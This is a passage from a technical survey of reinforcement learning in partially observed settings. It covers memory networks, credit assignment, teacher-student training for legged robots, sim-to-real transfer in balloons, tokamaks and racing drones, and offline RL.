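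*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) reports that an LSTM reading single Atari frames matched DQN with stacked frames as early as 2015. Even so, researchers mostly used recurrent agents as a weak baseline for more specialised methods. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, argued that the baseline was weak because people had implemented it badly. Their carefully built version matched or beat the specialised method in 18 of 21 simulated environments that the developers of those methods had used. These environments had hidden joint positions, unknown friction, unknown goals or delayed rewards.

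The details that mattered were ordinary design choices. When the policy and the value function shared one recurrent network, the agent failed to learn even two simple tasks, probably because the value function's training signal swamped the policy's. The choice between an LSTM and a GRU, a simpler network with two gates instead of three, made little difference. The table shows how much a single change could raise the return in the environments where it mattered most.

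| Change | Task | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add past rewards to the input | Walker, speeds hidden | 982 | 1,345 |
| Replace the TD3 algorithm with SAC | Ant, speeds hidden | 311 | 2,124 |
| Train on 5 steps of history instead of 64 | Walker, positions hidden | 121 | 264 |
| Train on 400 steps of history instead of 64 | Cheetah, target speed hidden | −85 | −75 |

The best history length differed between tasks, so engineers have one more setting to tune. Ni and colleagues also tuned many settings and reported the best configuration for each benchmark, which favours their agent. The study shows convincingly that earlier baselines were poorly tuned, but it is weaker evidence that recurrent agents are better than specialised ones. In one comparison, the recurrent agent took 17.5 times as long as a memoryless one for the same number of steps.

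Surprisingly, agents that received the hidden state as an input often scored lower than the recurrent agent that had to infer it. The researchers attributed this to the settings, which they had tuned for the recurrent agent.

### Checking that a task needs memory

Tao and colleagues got the same result in the popular masked-control tasks, which hide a simulated robot's joint positions or speeds. Since 8 of the 21 environments in the 2021 study were masked-control tasks, part of the recurrent agent's success there may have depended little on memory.

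The POBAX benchmark includes only memory-improvable tasks, in which agents score clearly higher when they receive more of the state. Of the masked-control tasks, it includes only Walker and HalfCheetah with positions hidden. Even on these two tasks, the full-state agent uses a recurrent network because it scored better with one.

The other tasks hide information in more varied ways. In RockSample, a rover must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, using a sensor that is always accurate next to a rock but only 75% accurate from the far side of the grid. The tasks also include Battleship, mazes in which the agent sees six squares at a time, robots controlled from single camera images, and a version of Crafter without the panel that lists the player's supplies.

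The researchers tested three agents, all trained with PPO. One used a recurrent network. Another was also trained to reduce the lambda discrepancy, the gap between two value functions that can reveal hidden state. The third used Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores its earlier internal results. Over 30 runs per task, all three scored above the memoryless agent and below the agent with more information.

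Perfect memory might not close the whole gap in every task, but it would in Battleship, because the upper reference there comes from a strategy that uses only the record of hits and misses. The trained agents fell short of that reference.

These tasks also require a lot of experience. Agents trained on the second maze for 100 million steps, which would take a robot making ten decisions a second about 116 days. The researchers left a third maze out of the benchmark because all three algorithms struggled to find its single, distant reward.

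### What transformers add

A transformer stores past observations and, at each step, computes how much weight to give each one. It can use an observation from 1,500 steps ago as directly as the most recent one. However, it needs more computation at each step and can store only a fixed amount of history.

It was unclear whether transformers helped agents remember or helped them trace rewards to actions. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates the two abilities by defining a length for each.

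*Memory length* is the smallest number of recent steps that gives the same answer as the whole history. It can be defined for predicting the reward, predicting the next observation, the value function and the policy's choice of action. The best policy provably never needs more memory than the longer of the lengths for reward and next observation. This bound is useful because a designer can often work out those two lengths from the rules of the task.

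*Credit assignment length* measures how long a good action takes to prove itself. For a given situation and policy it is

$$c=\min\{\,n:\;G_n(a^\star)>G_n(a)\ \text{for every worse action } a\,\}$$

where $G_n(a)$ is the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards after action $a$, and $a^\star$ is an action with the highest expected return. The length for a policy is the largest value in any situation it reaches, and the length for a task is the smallest value among its best policies. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the credit assignment length is the whole episode.

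The two lengths can differ widely. In the game with the key and the door, the best policy needs hardly any memory, because the agent should walk to the door whether or not it has the key. But picking up the key doesn't affect the reward until the agent reaches the door, so the credit assignment length covers most of the episode. Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths for about 30 existing tasks and found that several supposed tests of memory also required long credit assignment.

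"When Do Transformers Shine in RL?" introduces two versions of a T-shaped maze. In the *passive* version, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. It receives a small penalty at each step if it has fallen behind schedule, and a reward of 1 for turning the right way. A wrong step is penalized immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1, but the memory length is the whole episode. An agent without memory can walk down the corridor without penalty and guess which way to turn, for an average reward of 0.5.

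In the *active* version, the information is one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to step away from the goal to get it. That step doesn't affect the rewards until the final turn, so the credit assignment length is also the whole episode. Neither version requires much exploration, because the small penalties guide the agent along the corridor.

"When Do Transformers Shine in RL?" (Ni et al., 2023) compares transformers and LSTMs as the memory network in agents trained with a variant of DQN for up to 10 million steps, with everything else unchanged. In the passive maze, the agent sees a cue at the start and must recall it at a junction. Transformers solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250 and scored below the 0.5 that guessing earns. In the active maze, the agent must first go to the cue to see it, and both networks failed at 250. The transformer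 had already remembered a cue for six times as long, and its agents did reach the junction, so the problem was credit assignment, which here means learning that the early detour to the cue led to the later reward.

Attention shortens the path from an old observation to the present decision, but it does not change the bootstrapped training target, so the benefit of that first step to the left still has to pass back through about 250 updates. The agent also gains nothing from the information until it has learned to use it, as with listening in the tiger problem.

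Transformers helped at moderate lengths of around 100 steps, where extra layers improved results. Four layers were no better than two, and neither helped at 250 steps.

The record of 1,500 steps was also set with a very simple input. In a version with images, the agent saw a colour, collected apples and then had to choose the door of the same colour. Once the memory length passed 120, transformers did only slightly better than LSTMs and picked the right door about a third of the time, close to chance. As the number of apples grew, the final reward had become a small part of the total.

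Transformers needed more data than LSTMs on short tasks. They learned more slowly over 1.5 million steps in most of the tasks using simulated robots with hidden positions or speeds, where two consecutive positions are enough to work out a speed. All the experiments used small transformers of one design, trained from scratch, so they don't rule out better results from larger or pretrained ones.

### Remembering, forgetting and newer designs

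Later work supports treating memory and credit assignment as separate problems. In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built tasks with adjustable memory demands, and agents generally performed worse as those demands increased. When they delayed the rewards in tasks where the best policy needs no memory, agents with memory did no better than a memoryless network.

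An agent must also replace outdated information. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) chained T-mazes so that each corridor has a new sign that cancels the previous one. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which agents made every turn correctly, with corridors of random length up to 10 steps.

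| Memory | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 10 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| GTrXL (a transformer) | 57 | 16 | 1 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 91 | 6 | 0 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Fast and Forgetful Memory, in which old information fades at a fixed rate, handled ten corridors perfectly when each was exactly 5 steps long, but it seems to have relied on that regular timing. An LSTM's forget gate responds to what the agent observes, so it can clear the memory whenever a new sign appears. A recurrent network without gates succeeded in far fewer settings, which supports this explanation.

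The transformer's 57% on a single short corridor is hard to reconcile with a transformer's success at 1,500 steps in the 2023 study. The two experiments used different transformer designs and learning algorithms, and Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that their transformer trains badly when rewards are rare. So a ranking of memory networks from one set-up may not hold in another. The LSTM solved only 52% of episodes in an easy task of remembering one coloured cube, which the other three memories solved every time. With three cubes that could jump to new places, every agent scored 0.

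Bhethanabhotla and colleagues revived a 2016 design that multiplies the memory at each step by a matrix that rotates it without shrinking it, so stored values don't fade. On POBAX, replacing the usual recurrent network with this design roughly doubled the return on the smaller RockSample task but gave no clear final gain in a T-maze with a 75-step corridor. The largest gains came in Crafter, but their size is unreliable because the researchers couldn't reproduce the published baseline. They also tuned their own networks for most tasks and ran only five seeds. A memory that never fades might do poorly in the chained mazes, but they didn't test that.

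### Training with the true state

A simulator contains exact values for things that a robot's sensors don't measure, such as the friction under its feet or the weight of its load. Designers call these values *privileged information* because they are available only in training.

During training, engineers can give the hidden state to the value function, which the robot doesn't need once training ends. In the example of the two identical grey corridors, the value function could then tell the corridors apart, so bootstrapping would work. The policy would still have to act on sensor readings alone.

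Developers can also train two policies in turn. The *teacher* sees the true state, so nothing is hidden from it, and learns by reinforcement learning. The *student* sees only the current and past observations that the real machine will have, and learns to imitate the teacher by supervised learning. At each step, the student gets the teacher's action to copy instead of a reward.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used this method to make the four-legged ANYmal robot walk over rough ground without cameras. Their teacher received the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any pushes on the body. It compressed these into a short list of numbers, $\bar l$, and chose an action $\bar a$. The student received a history of readings from the joints and the motion sensor, and training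 reduced

$$(\bar a-a)^2+(\bar l-l)^2$$

where $a$ is the student's action and $l$ is its estimate of the teacher's list. The student controlled the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher supplied the right answer for each state that the student reached. Had the student trained only on the teacher's own walks, it would never have learned to recover from its own mistakes.

The two stages were necessary. A policy with the same body sensors and network as the student, but trained directly by reinforcement learning, failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time. The sensors provided enough information, but the policy could not learn from reward how to use it.

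Training used only rigid ground, yet the robot walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. On moss it averaged 0.45 metres per second, compared with 0.20 with the earlier hand-designed controller. In the forest it never fell, while with the older controller it often did. Two robots used the learned controller in four one-hour missions of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration competition, without any failures. When a foot hit a step, the robot lifted that foot higher on the next swing, although nobody had programmed this reflex. The researchers could also reconstruct the height of the ground near the feet from the student's internal activations.

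### Rapid motor adaptation

In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the student to infer only the hidden conditions and kept the teacher's walking policy. They used a 12-kilogram robot, the Unitree A1. The hidden conditions were 17 numbers: the load's mass and position (3), the strength of each motor (12), the friction (1) and the height of the ground (1). A network compressed these into 8 numbers, and the walking policy learned to use them over 1.2 billion simulated steps. At 100 steps per second, that is about 139 days of walking, but the training took roughly a day on a desktop computer.

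A second network, the *adaptation module*, then learned to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. It can do this because the same command moves a leg differently when the robot is heavily loaded or slipping. The module updates its estimate ten times a second, and the walking policy uses the latest estimate to act a hundred times a second.

The table compares the approach with alternatives in simulation, with conditions that changed during each episode and sometimes lay outside the training range.

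| Method | Success rate (%) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy given the true 8 numbers | 76.2 | 1.35 |
| RMA | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| One cautious policy for all conditions | 62.4 | 1.13 |
| Estimate all 17 conditions directly | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| RMA without the adaptation module | 52.1 | 1.15 |
| Adjust the 8 numbers by trial runs | 41.7 | 0.95 |

With half a second of history, the policy performed nearly as well as one that was given the hidden conditions. Estimating all 17 conditions worked much worse, probably because some of them affect the robot's movement in similar ways. A heavier load and weaker motors can both make a leg move less than intended, and the policy only needs to know how to respond.

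The same policy then ran on the real robot without further training. It never failed in trials on sand, mud, tall grass and a hiking trail. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down stairs, which were not part of its training, and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. On an oily plastic sheet, two of the estimated numbers changed when the feet began to slip, and the robot kept its balance in 90% of runs. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per condition, so 80% there means four successes.

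Neither robot could infer what the ground was like before touching it. Lee and colleagues point out that their robot would walk off a cliff if an operator told it to, and Kumar and colleagues name an onboard camera as the next step.

### When the student can't copy the teacher

Privileged training suits walking because walking itself reveals the hidden conditions. Every step produces evidence about friction and load, and the teacher's ordinary gait provides as much of it as the student needs. Copying the teacher fails when an agent has to take special actions to get information.

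In the tiger problem, a teacher that can see the tiger opens the safe door every time and never listens. A student trained to copy it learns that the teacher opens each door half the time, so it opens doors at random and loses 45 per step on average, while the best rule earns 1.08.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a similar example. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, and it can see only a short distance. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead. It should walk towards one end and turn back if it sees that the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. Its teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, so until the student sees an end, the teacher's advice is equally likely to be left or right. A student that copies those odds wanders for 81 steps on average before it sees either end,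 and needs about 91 in all. A student trained to minimise squared error, as the legged robots were, would average left and right and stand still.

More data or a larger network can't fix this, because even the best possible copy of the teacher is a bad policy. One remedy is to change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains both policies together and lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from what the student would do, steering it toward behaviour the student can imitate. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher to information the student could recover from its own observations. In several environments this method narrowed the gap and learned faster than reinforcement learning from images. But a teacher with less information also has to search, so it faces more of the original problem.

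The same failure appears in models that answer questions about pictures. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher received a close-up of the relevant part of an image, while the student received the whole image and a tool for requesting close-ups. Copying the teacher's answers made the student use the tool less, since the teacher never needed it. The paper distinguishes noticing that a closer look would help, finding where to look, and answering once the view is good. Imitation trains only the answering, so the paper adds rewards for results that can be checked. Those rewards arrive after the look that made the answer possible, so learning to gather information is also a credit assignment problem.

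## Training in a simulator and transferring to the real system

The legged robots that learned from a teacher trained entirely in a simulator, a program that calculates how the real machine would respond to each action. A simulator eases all three obstacles. Experience accumulates quickly because computers can run many copies of a task in parallel, often faster than real time. Rewards can arrive at every step because the program can calculate how far the robot is from its goal. The simulator also provides the true state, which the value function can use in training even if the policy can't. But engineers have to deal with the *reality gap*, the differences between the simulator and the real system that can make a policy succeed in one and fail in the other.

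### From a model to a frozen policy

Engineers begin by writing equations for the system and fitting the constants to measurements. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this for Swift, an autonomous racing drone, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. They fitted the aerodynamic forces to recorded flights because these forces are hard to calculate from first principles. They also modelled the battery's changing voltage and the drone's standard motor controller, whose commands they could predict to within 1%.

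Some constants stay uncertain, or change from day to day. In *domain randomisation*, engineers give each simulated episode different values for these quantities and train one policy to do well on average:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[G_0\mid \pi_\theta,\xi\big]\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ (xi) is a list of quantities such as mass, friction and sensor delay, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws them, and $G_0$ is the return of the whole episode. If the ranges are wide enough, the real system is one of the variations they cover. Engineers also randomly vary the colours, lighting, backgrounds and noise in camera images.

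Making a policy robust to varied conditions also makes it more cautious. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second needs 6.4 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and 12.7 metres if it is 0.4. A policy that can't tell which surface it is on, and has to be safe on both, must always start braking 12.7 metres from the wall ahead. If the real coefficient is 0.3, outside the training range, the vehicle still hits the wall at 5 metres per second. A policy with memory can avoid some of this caution by estimating the friction while driving, as the adaptation module in RMA did.

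After training, engineers *freeze* the policy, so its parameters no longer change. They usually also remove the random exploration, check that the network runs fast enough on the real system's computer, and then test the policy on hardware.

### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, used balloons about 20 kilometres up to provide internet access. The balloons had no sideways propulsion and could only rise, sink or stay level, so steering meant finding an altitude where the wind blew in a useful direction. The usual task was to stay within 50 kilometres of a point on the ground. Candido (2020), then Loon's chief technology officer, wrote in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an exhaustive planner would have to compare about $3^{960}$ sequences of decisions. At one decision every three minutes,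 960 decisions cover two days.

The winds were the hard part to simulate, because forecasts are often wrong and a balloon measures only the wind around it. According to Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere*, a magazine report on the work, the team trained on historical wind records and filled the gaps with random noise. An open simulator that Google researchers released later, which Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, describe, has a similar structure:

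$$W_{\text{true}}=W_{\text{forecast}}+b$$

All three quantities vary with position, altitude and time, and $b$ is random noise representing the forecast's errors. The agent never observes $b$ directly. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the error at other altitudes by comparing the forecast with the winds the balloon has measured. If the forecast is 5 metres per second and the balloon measures 8, the model raises the estimate by almost 3 at nearby altitudes and by very little far above or below, where the uncertainty is also greater. The policy receives both the estimate and the uncertainty for each altitude. This is a rough belief state, from which the agent can learn when a distant altitude is worth exploring.

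The team trained its network on tens of millions of simulated flight hours and put a safety layer around it. The algorithm was a form of Q-learning that predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. In July 2019 the team flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker, a controller Loon's engineers had refined over years. The learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. A later version steered a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and almost 3,000 flight hours. Candido reports that it kept them in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power, although Cosmos described the power use as comparable. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the average time in range at about 55%.

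Bellemare and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2020, when Loon was already using the controller in its normal operations. This was a full deployment, but a short one, because Loon closed in 2021. Loon attributed the closure to a journey that was "much longer and riskier than hoped", and the navigation system doesn't seem to have been the reason.

Later work has mostly stayed in simulation, and some of it casts doubt on whether the problem needed reinforcement learning. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, point out that earlier studies had compared learned controllers mainly with hand-written rules. Their controller has no training phase. It simulates a plan using the forecast, improves the plan by gradient descent, carries out the first few steps and plans again. In the open simulator it kept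 the balloon in range 24% longer than Loon's learned controller, or about 1.8 extra hours a day, and it still did better with simplified wind and balloon models. However, it needs more computation in flight and has not flown on a real balloon. A planner's performance might also drop more than a learned policy's when real forecast errors differ from the simulated noise.

### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for fusion. The plasma has to keep a certain shape and position and can become unstable within milliseconds. Conventional control uses several controllers and a program that calculates the plasma's shape in real time, and engineers have to redesign much of this for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues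 (2022) replaced this system with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network took magnetic sensor readings and coil currents as input and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

The plasma simulator solved the equations for the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, which made it slow by the standards of reinforcement learning. The team therefore ran 5,000 copies in parallel and reused the data with an off-policy algorithm. Training generally took one to three days. Sample efficiency therefore still matters in simulation when each step takes a long time to compute.

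The reward at every step measured how close the plasma was to the requested shape, position and current, which made credit assignment easy. A one-second run contains 10,000 decisions, but the team used a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 decisions, or 10 milliseconds.

The sensors don't directly measure the plasma's electrical resistance or the distribution of pressure and current inside it. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for these from ranges found in earlier experiments, and the agent couldn't observe them. The policy had no memory because it had to produce an answer within 50 microseconds. The value function had no such limit, so the team gave it a recurrent network, which did better than a memoryless one with almost five times as many parameters.

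Degrave and colleagues also knew where their simulator was unreliable, so they ended simulated episodes that entered those conditions and penalised the agent for reaching them. In one experiment they discouraged coil currents near zero, because the real power supplies sometimes stuck at zero output when a current changed direction.

The frozen networks ran on TCV without adjustment. The team considered errors within 5 kiloamperes of the target current and 2 centimetres of the target shape reasonable for a basic test. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

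| Plasma | Shape error (cm) | Current error (kA) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Tall, highly unstable plasma | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Heated plasma in a shape proposed for the ITER reactor | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Reversed D shape (negative triangularity) | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| "Snowflake", which spreads out the escaping particles | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Degrave and colleagues could only infer the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, which are typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, so the smallest errors are close to the limit of what they could measure. They also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. The experiments lasted a second or two, and a conventional controller started each plasma before handing over to the policy. They recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown on machines that can't tolerate a sudden loss of the plasma,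 because training in a simulator doesn't guarantee that the policy avoids one.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to DIII-D, a larger American tokamak. The simulator also modelled the plasma's temperature, and the value function received exact, noise-free measurements. The first controllers trained on plasmas that cooled during every episode. When the real plasma received more heating than the reference run, one of these controllers kept it centred but let its outer edge move much closer to the wall. The team then trained new controllers in the same basic simulator, with temperature profiles that varied between episodes but stayed constant within each one. These kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the plasma's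 position. Each controller works for only one wiring of the coils, which operators may change to get a new shape.

Work has spread to other machines and problems. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) cites research on learned magnetic control for the WEST and HL-3 tokamaks. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a disturbance that can end a plasma run. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to shut plasmas down safely. Neural networks can also speed up conventional control without replacing it, as in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026), which reports tests on the British tokamak MAST Upgrade. All of this is experimental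 work on research machines.

### A racing drone corrected by 50 seconds of flight

Drone racers fly through gates at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres per hour, guided by video from an onboard camera. Swift estimated its position from its camera and motion sensors, and a small network turned that estimate into thrust and rotation commands. At each step, the network's reward was the distance gained toward the next gate, plus small terms for keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, minus a penalty for crashing. As with potential-based shaping, flying back and forth earned nothing. The value function also received the drone's exact position, orientation and speed.

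Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 100 simulated drones for 100 million steps in total, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. At 100 decisions a second, one real drone would need almost 12 days of flying to take that many steps. They then flew the first policy on the real track while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position, and used about 50 seconds of this flight to correct the simulator instead of randomising the drone's physics.

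The recordings showed two kinds of error. The onboard position estimate drifted randomly, so the team fitted Gaussian processes from which the simulator could draw a new, plausible drift each time. The errors in the drone's predicted acceleration were mostly repeatable, so for each simulated moment the simulator looked up the five most similar recorded moments and used their errors as a correction. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of recording and correction changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

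To see how much the correction mattered, the researchers compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained without corrections, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed fastest path. All of them finished the track under ideal conditions, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic drag or position errors, none of the alternatives completed a lap, while Swift finished every time. Swift had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of errors. The alternatives did better when given the same model of position errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

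In 2022 Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift couldn't see its opponent, had not learned to recover from a crash, and depended on the track looking as it had during training. It had the advantage of reacting in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots.

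Later teams removed the need for external cameras. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a drone that was competitive with a champion in an arena that had none. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers banned all external positioning aids. It beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament. The organisers' results list no finishing time for the human pilot in any of the three heats, or for either drone in the final, so winning depended partly on not crashing.

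The Abu Dhabi team used wide randomisation rather than correction, varying most of the drone's physical constants by 40% to 50% during training. The policy sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Real flight times closely matched the simulated ones, but simulated crash rates didn't predict the real ones well, because the simulator didn't accurately model errors in the position estimate. The network that won the time trial finished five of seven flights. Both crashes happened when the acceleration exceeded the range of the drone's sensor and spoiled the estimate. The team's most reliable network finished 88% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds. The fastest took about 16 seconds and had trained with narrower ranges for some constants and a different reward.

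### Making real images look simulated

Swift's dependence on the look of the track is an example of a visual gap, which also affects robots that pick up objects using a camera. RCAN, a 2019 method for robot grasping, narrows this gap by training a network in simulation to turn pictures with random colours and lighting into a plain, standard rendering of the same scene. On the real robot, the network converts camera images in the same way, so the grasping policy receives images close to those it trained on.

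Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite RCAN as achieving real-world grasping with 5,000 real grasp attempts instead of 580,000, a more than 100-fold reduction. RCAN still needed some real practice, and grasping is a short task with a clear result.

Training on synthetic images has since become common. The network that finds the gates for the Abu Dhabi drone trained on seven synthetic images for every real one, and the synthetic images had random backgrounds, colours and viewing angles. Simulator training has been harder to extend from grasping to everyday handling of objects. Tang and colleagues found that it worked less well for varied pick-and-place tasks, where developers have often had more success with human demonstrations.

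### Where transfer breaks down

Tang and colleagues attribute the success in walking and navigation partly to physics that is relatively stable and easy to simulate. Small errors matter more in contact between hard objects. If a surface has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a 1-millimetre error in an object's position changes the force by 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram load. A walking robot also touches hard ground, but it can correct a small error at the next step, whereas a part that enters a tight hole at the wrong angle may jam. Even so, simulator training has worked for some grasping, assembly and in-hand tasks, mainly where engineers could write a dense reward in advance.

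Soft objects are also harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a cloth modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 for its shape alone, which makes the simulator slower. Stretchiness and friction differ from one cloth to the next, so engineers have more constants to measure or randomise.

Nobody has equations for human behaviour from which to build a simulator. Tang and colleagues say there have been few successes with robots that work with humans because accurate simulation and real practice are both expensive. A model fitted to records of human behaviour can help, but it is least reliable for actions that nobody has tried. Markets pose a similar problem. An agent that practises on recorded prices learns that it can buy any amount at the listed price, but in a real market a large order would push the price up.

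When a simulator lacks the equations for an effect, engineers can sometimes use a learned world model instead, though its accuracy is limited by its data, or leave the effect out and hope that randomisation covers it. The DIII-D controllers show the risk of leaving it out. Randomising a quantity helps only if the simulator includes it and varies it roughly as it varies in reality.

### Whether a deployed policy should keep learning

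A good match between simulator and machine on the first day may not last. Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a policy only postpones this problem, and they identify four sources of change after deployment:

- The agent's own actions change its environment. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of video may change what its users like.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as seasons, worn parts or new regulations.
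- The goal changes, because the owners revise what they want.
- Situations arise that training never covered, including rare disasters that the agent wrongly treats as impossible.

They think domain randomisation wrongly assumes that a finite training phase can cover all this, because the world is more complex than any network can represent. A frozen policy then gets worse until someone notices and retrains it, and the cycle repeats. They note that the famous successes avoided the issue because they were brief or took place in settings that were stable or easy to simulate. This fits the plasma and drone experiments, which lasted seconds or minutes, but it fits Loon less well, since its balloons flew for weeks in changing winds.

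The argument applies only to what Behdin and colleagues call *measurable deployment*, where the agent can't reach the best possible policy but still receives a trustworthy reward. Many machines trained in simulators don't meet the second condition, because the dense reward that makes a simulator so useful is often unavailable on the real system. Swift's reward depended on its exact distance from the next gate, which, without external cameras, it could only estimate. The TCV team worked out the plasma's shape after each experiment, so their network could at best have learned between runs.

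There is also little evidence that continual learning works on physical machines. Behdin and colleagues built a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A frozen policy eventually failed, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. Their two commercial examples, the code editor Cursor and the ride service Lyft, are online services, where a bad decision does much less damage than a drone crash.

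Frozen policies have practical advantages that matter most when failure is dangerous. Testers can examine one fixed network thoroughly, list the ways it fails and set limits on where operators may use it. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If the network changes every night, those results apply to an earlier policy and, strictly, the testing has to start again. A fixed network is also easier to certify, because the version in use is the one an inspector approved. After an accident, investigators can feed it the recorded inputs and reproduce its decisions.

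Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't safe if the world changes, and will either degrade or need people to step in. For systems that keep learning, they recommend constant monitoring and a tested fallback policy. A frozen network can also adapt somewhat without changing its parameters, as RMA did, but only to the kinds of change it was trained on. Behdin and colleagues accept that a network that adapts through its memory could count as a continual learner, but consider how far this can go an open question.

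Loon compromised by releasing a series of numbered controllers, each trained in simulation before it flew. Behdin and colleagues would count regular retraining as continual learning if the agent decided when and how to update. They object to leaving that decision to people, who may act late or misjudge what needs to change. On a machine that can hurt someone, however, engineers also use the pause before each release to test the new policy.

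## Improving pretrained robots with real-world experience

Simulators are least useful for cloth, liquids, cardboard and other materials that are hard to model, so robots that handle everyday objects still learn partly on real machines. That used to take a lot of practice. Google trained QT-Opt, a 2018 system, on 580,000 grasp attempts by its robots. At ten seconds per attempt, that would take about 1,600 robot-hours for a single skill.

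Developers now often start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. They then use reinforcement learning to make the model faster and more reliable at particular tasks, sometimes with only a few hundred practice runs. Comparing this figure with QT-Opt's makes the newer methods look somewhat more data-efficient than they are, because pretraining can use tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. However, one pretrained model can be the starting point for many tasks.

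A good starting policy also makes exploration much easier. An untrained robot that moves its arms at random will almost never fold a shirt, so it gets little or no reward to learn from. A pretrained robot that succeeds half the time learns something from nearly every attempt.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning tries to use logged demonstrations and past practice runs to train a better policy than the ones that produced them. Ordinary Q-learning does this badly because its training target, $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, takes the highest estimated value over all possible next actions, including actions that never appear in the log. The network estimates values for these actions without any data on their results.

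Taking the maximum over estimated action values favours overestimates, as it does in DQN, and the error grows with the number of untried actions. If 100 untried actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. An online agent would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent never tries it, so the error stays and the policy ends up preferring the actions with the least data.

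One remedy is to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. *Conservative Q-learning* adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of recorded ones, so an unfamiliar action looks good only if the data support it. However, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that value estimates trained this way can be too conservative and poorly calibrated when the robot starts practising again.

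*Implicit Q-learning* avoids the problem by never asking for the value of an unrecorded action. It trains $V(s)$ on the values of the recorded actions only, with a lopsided loss:

$$\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|u^2,\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

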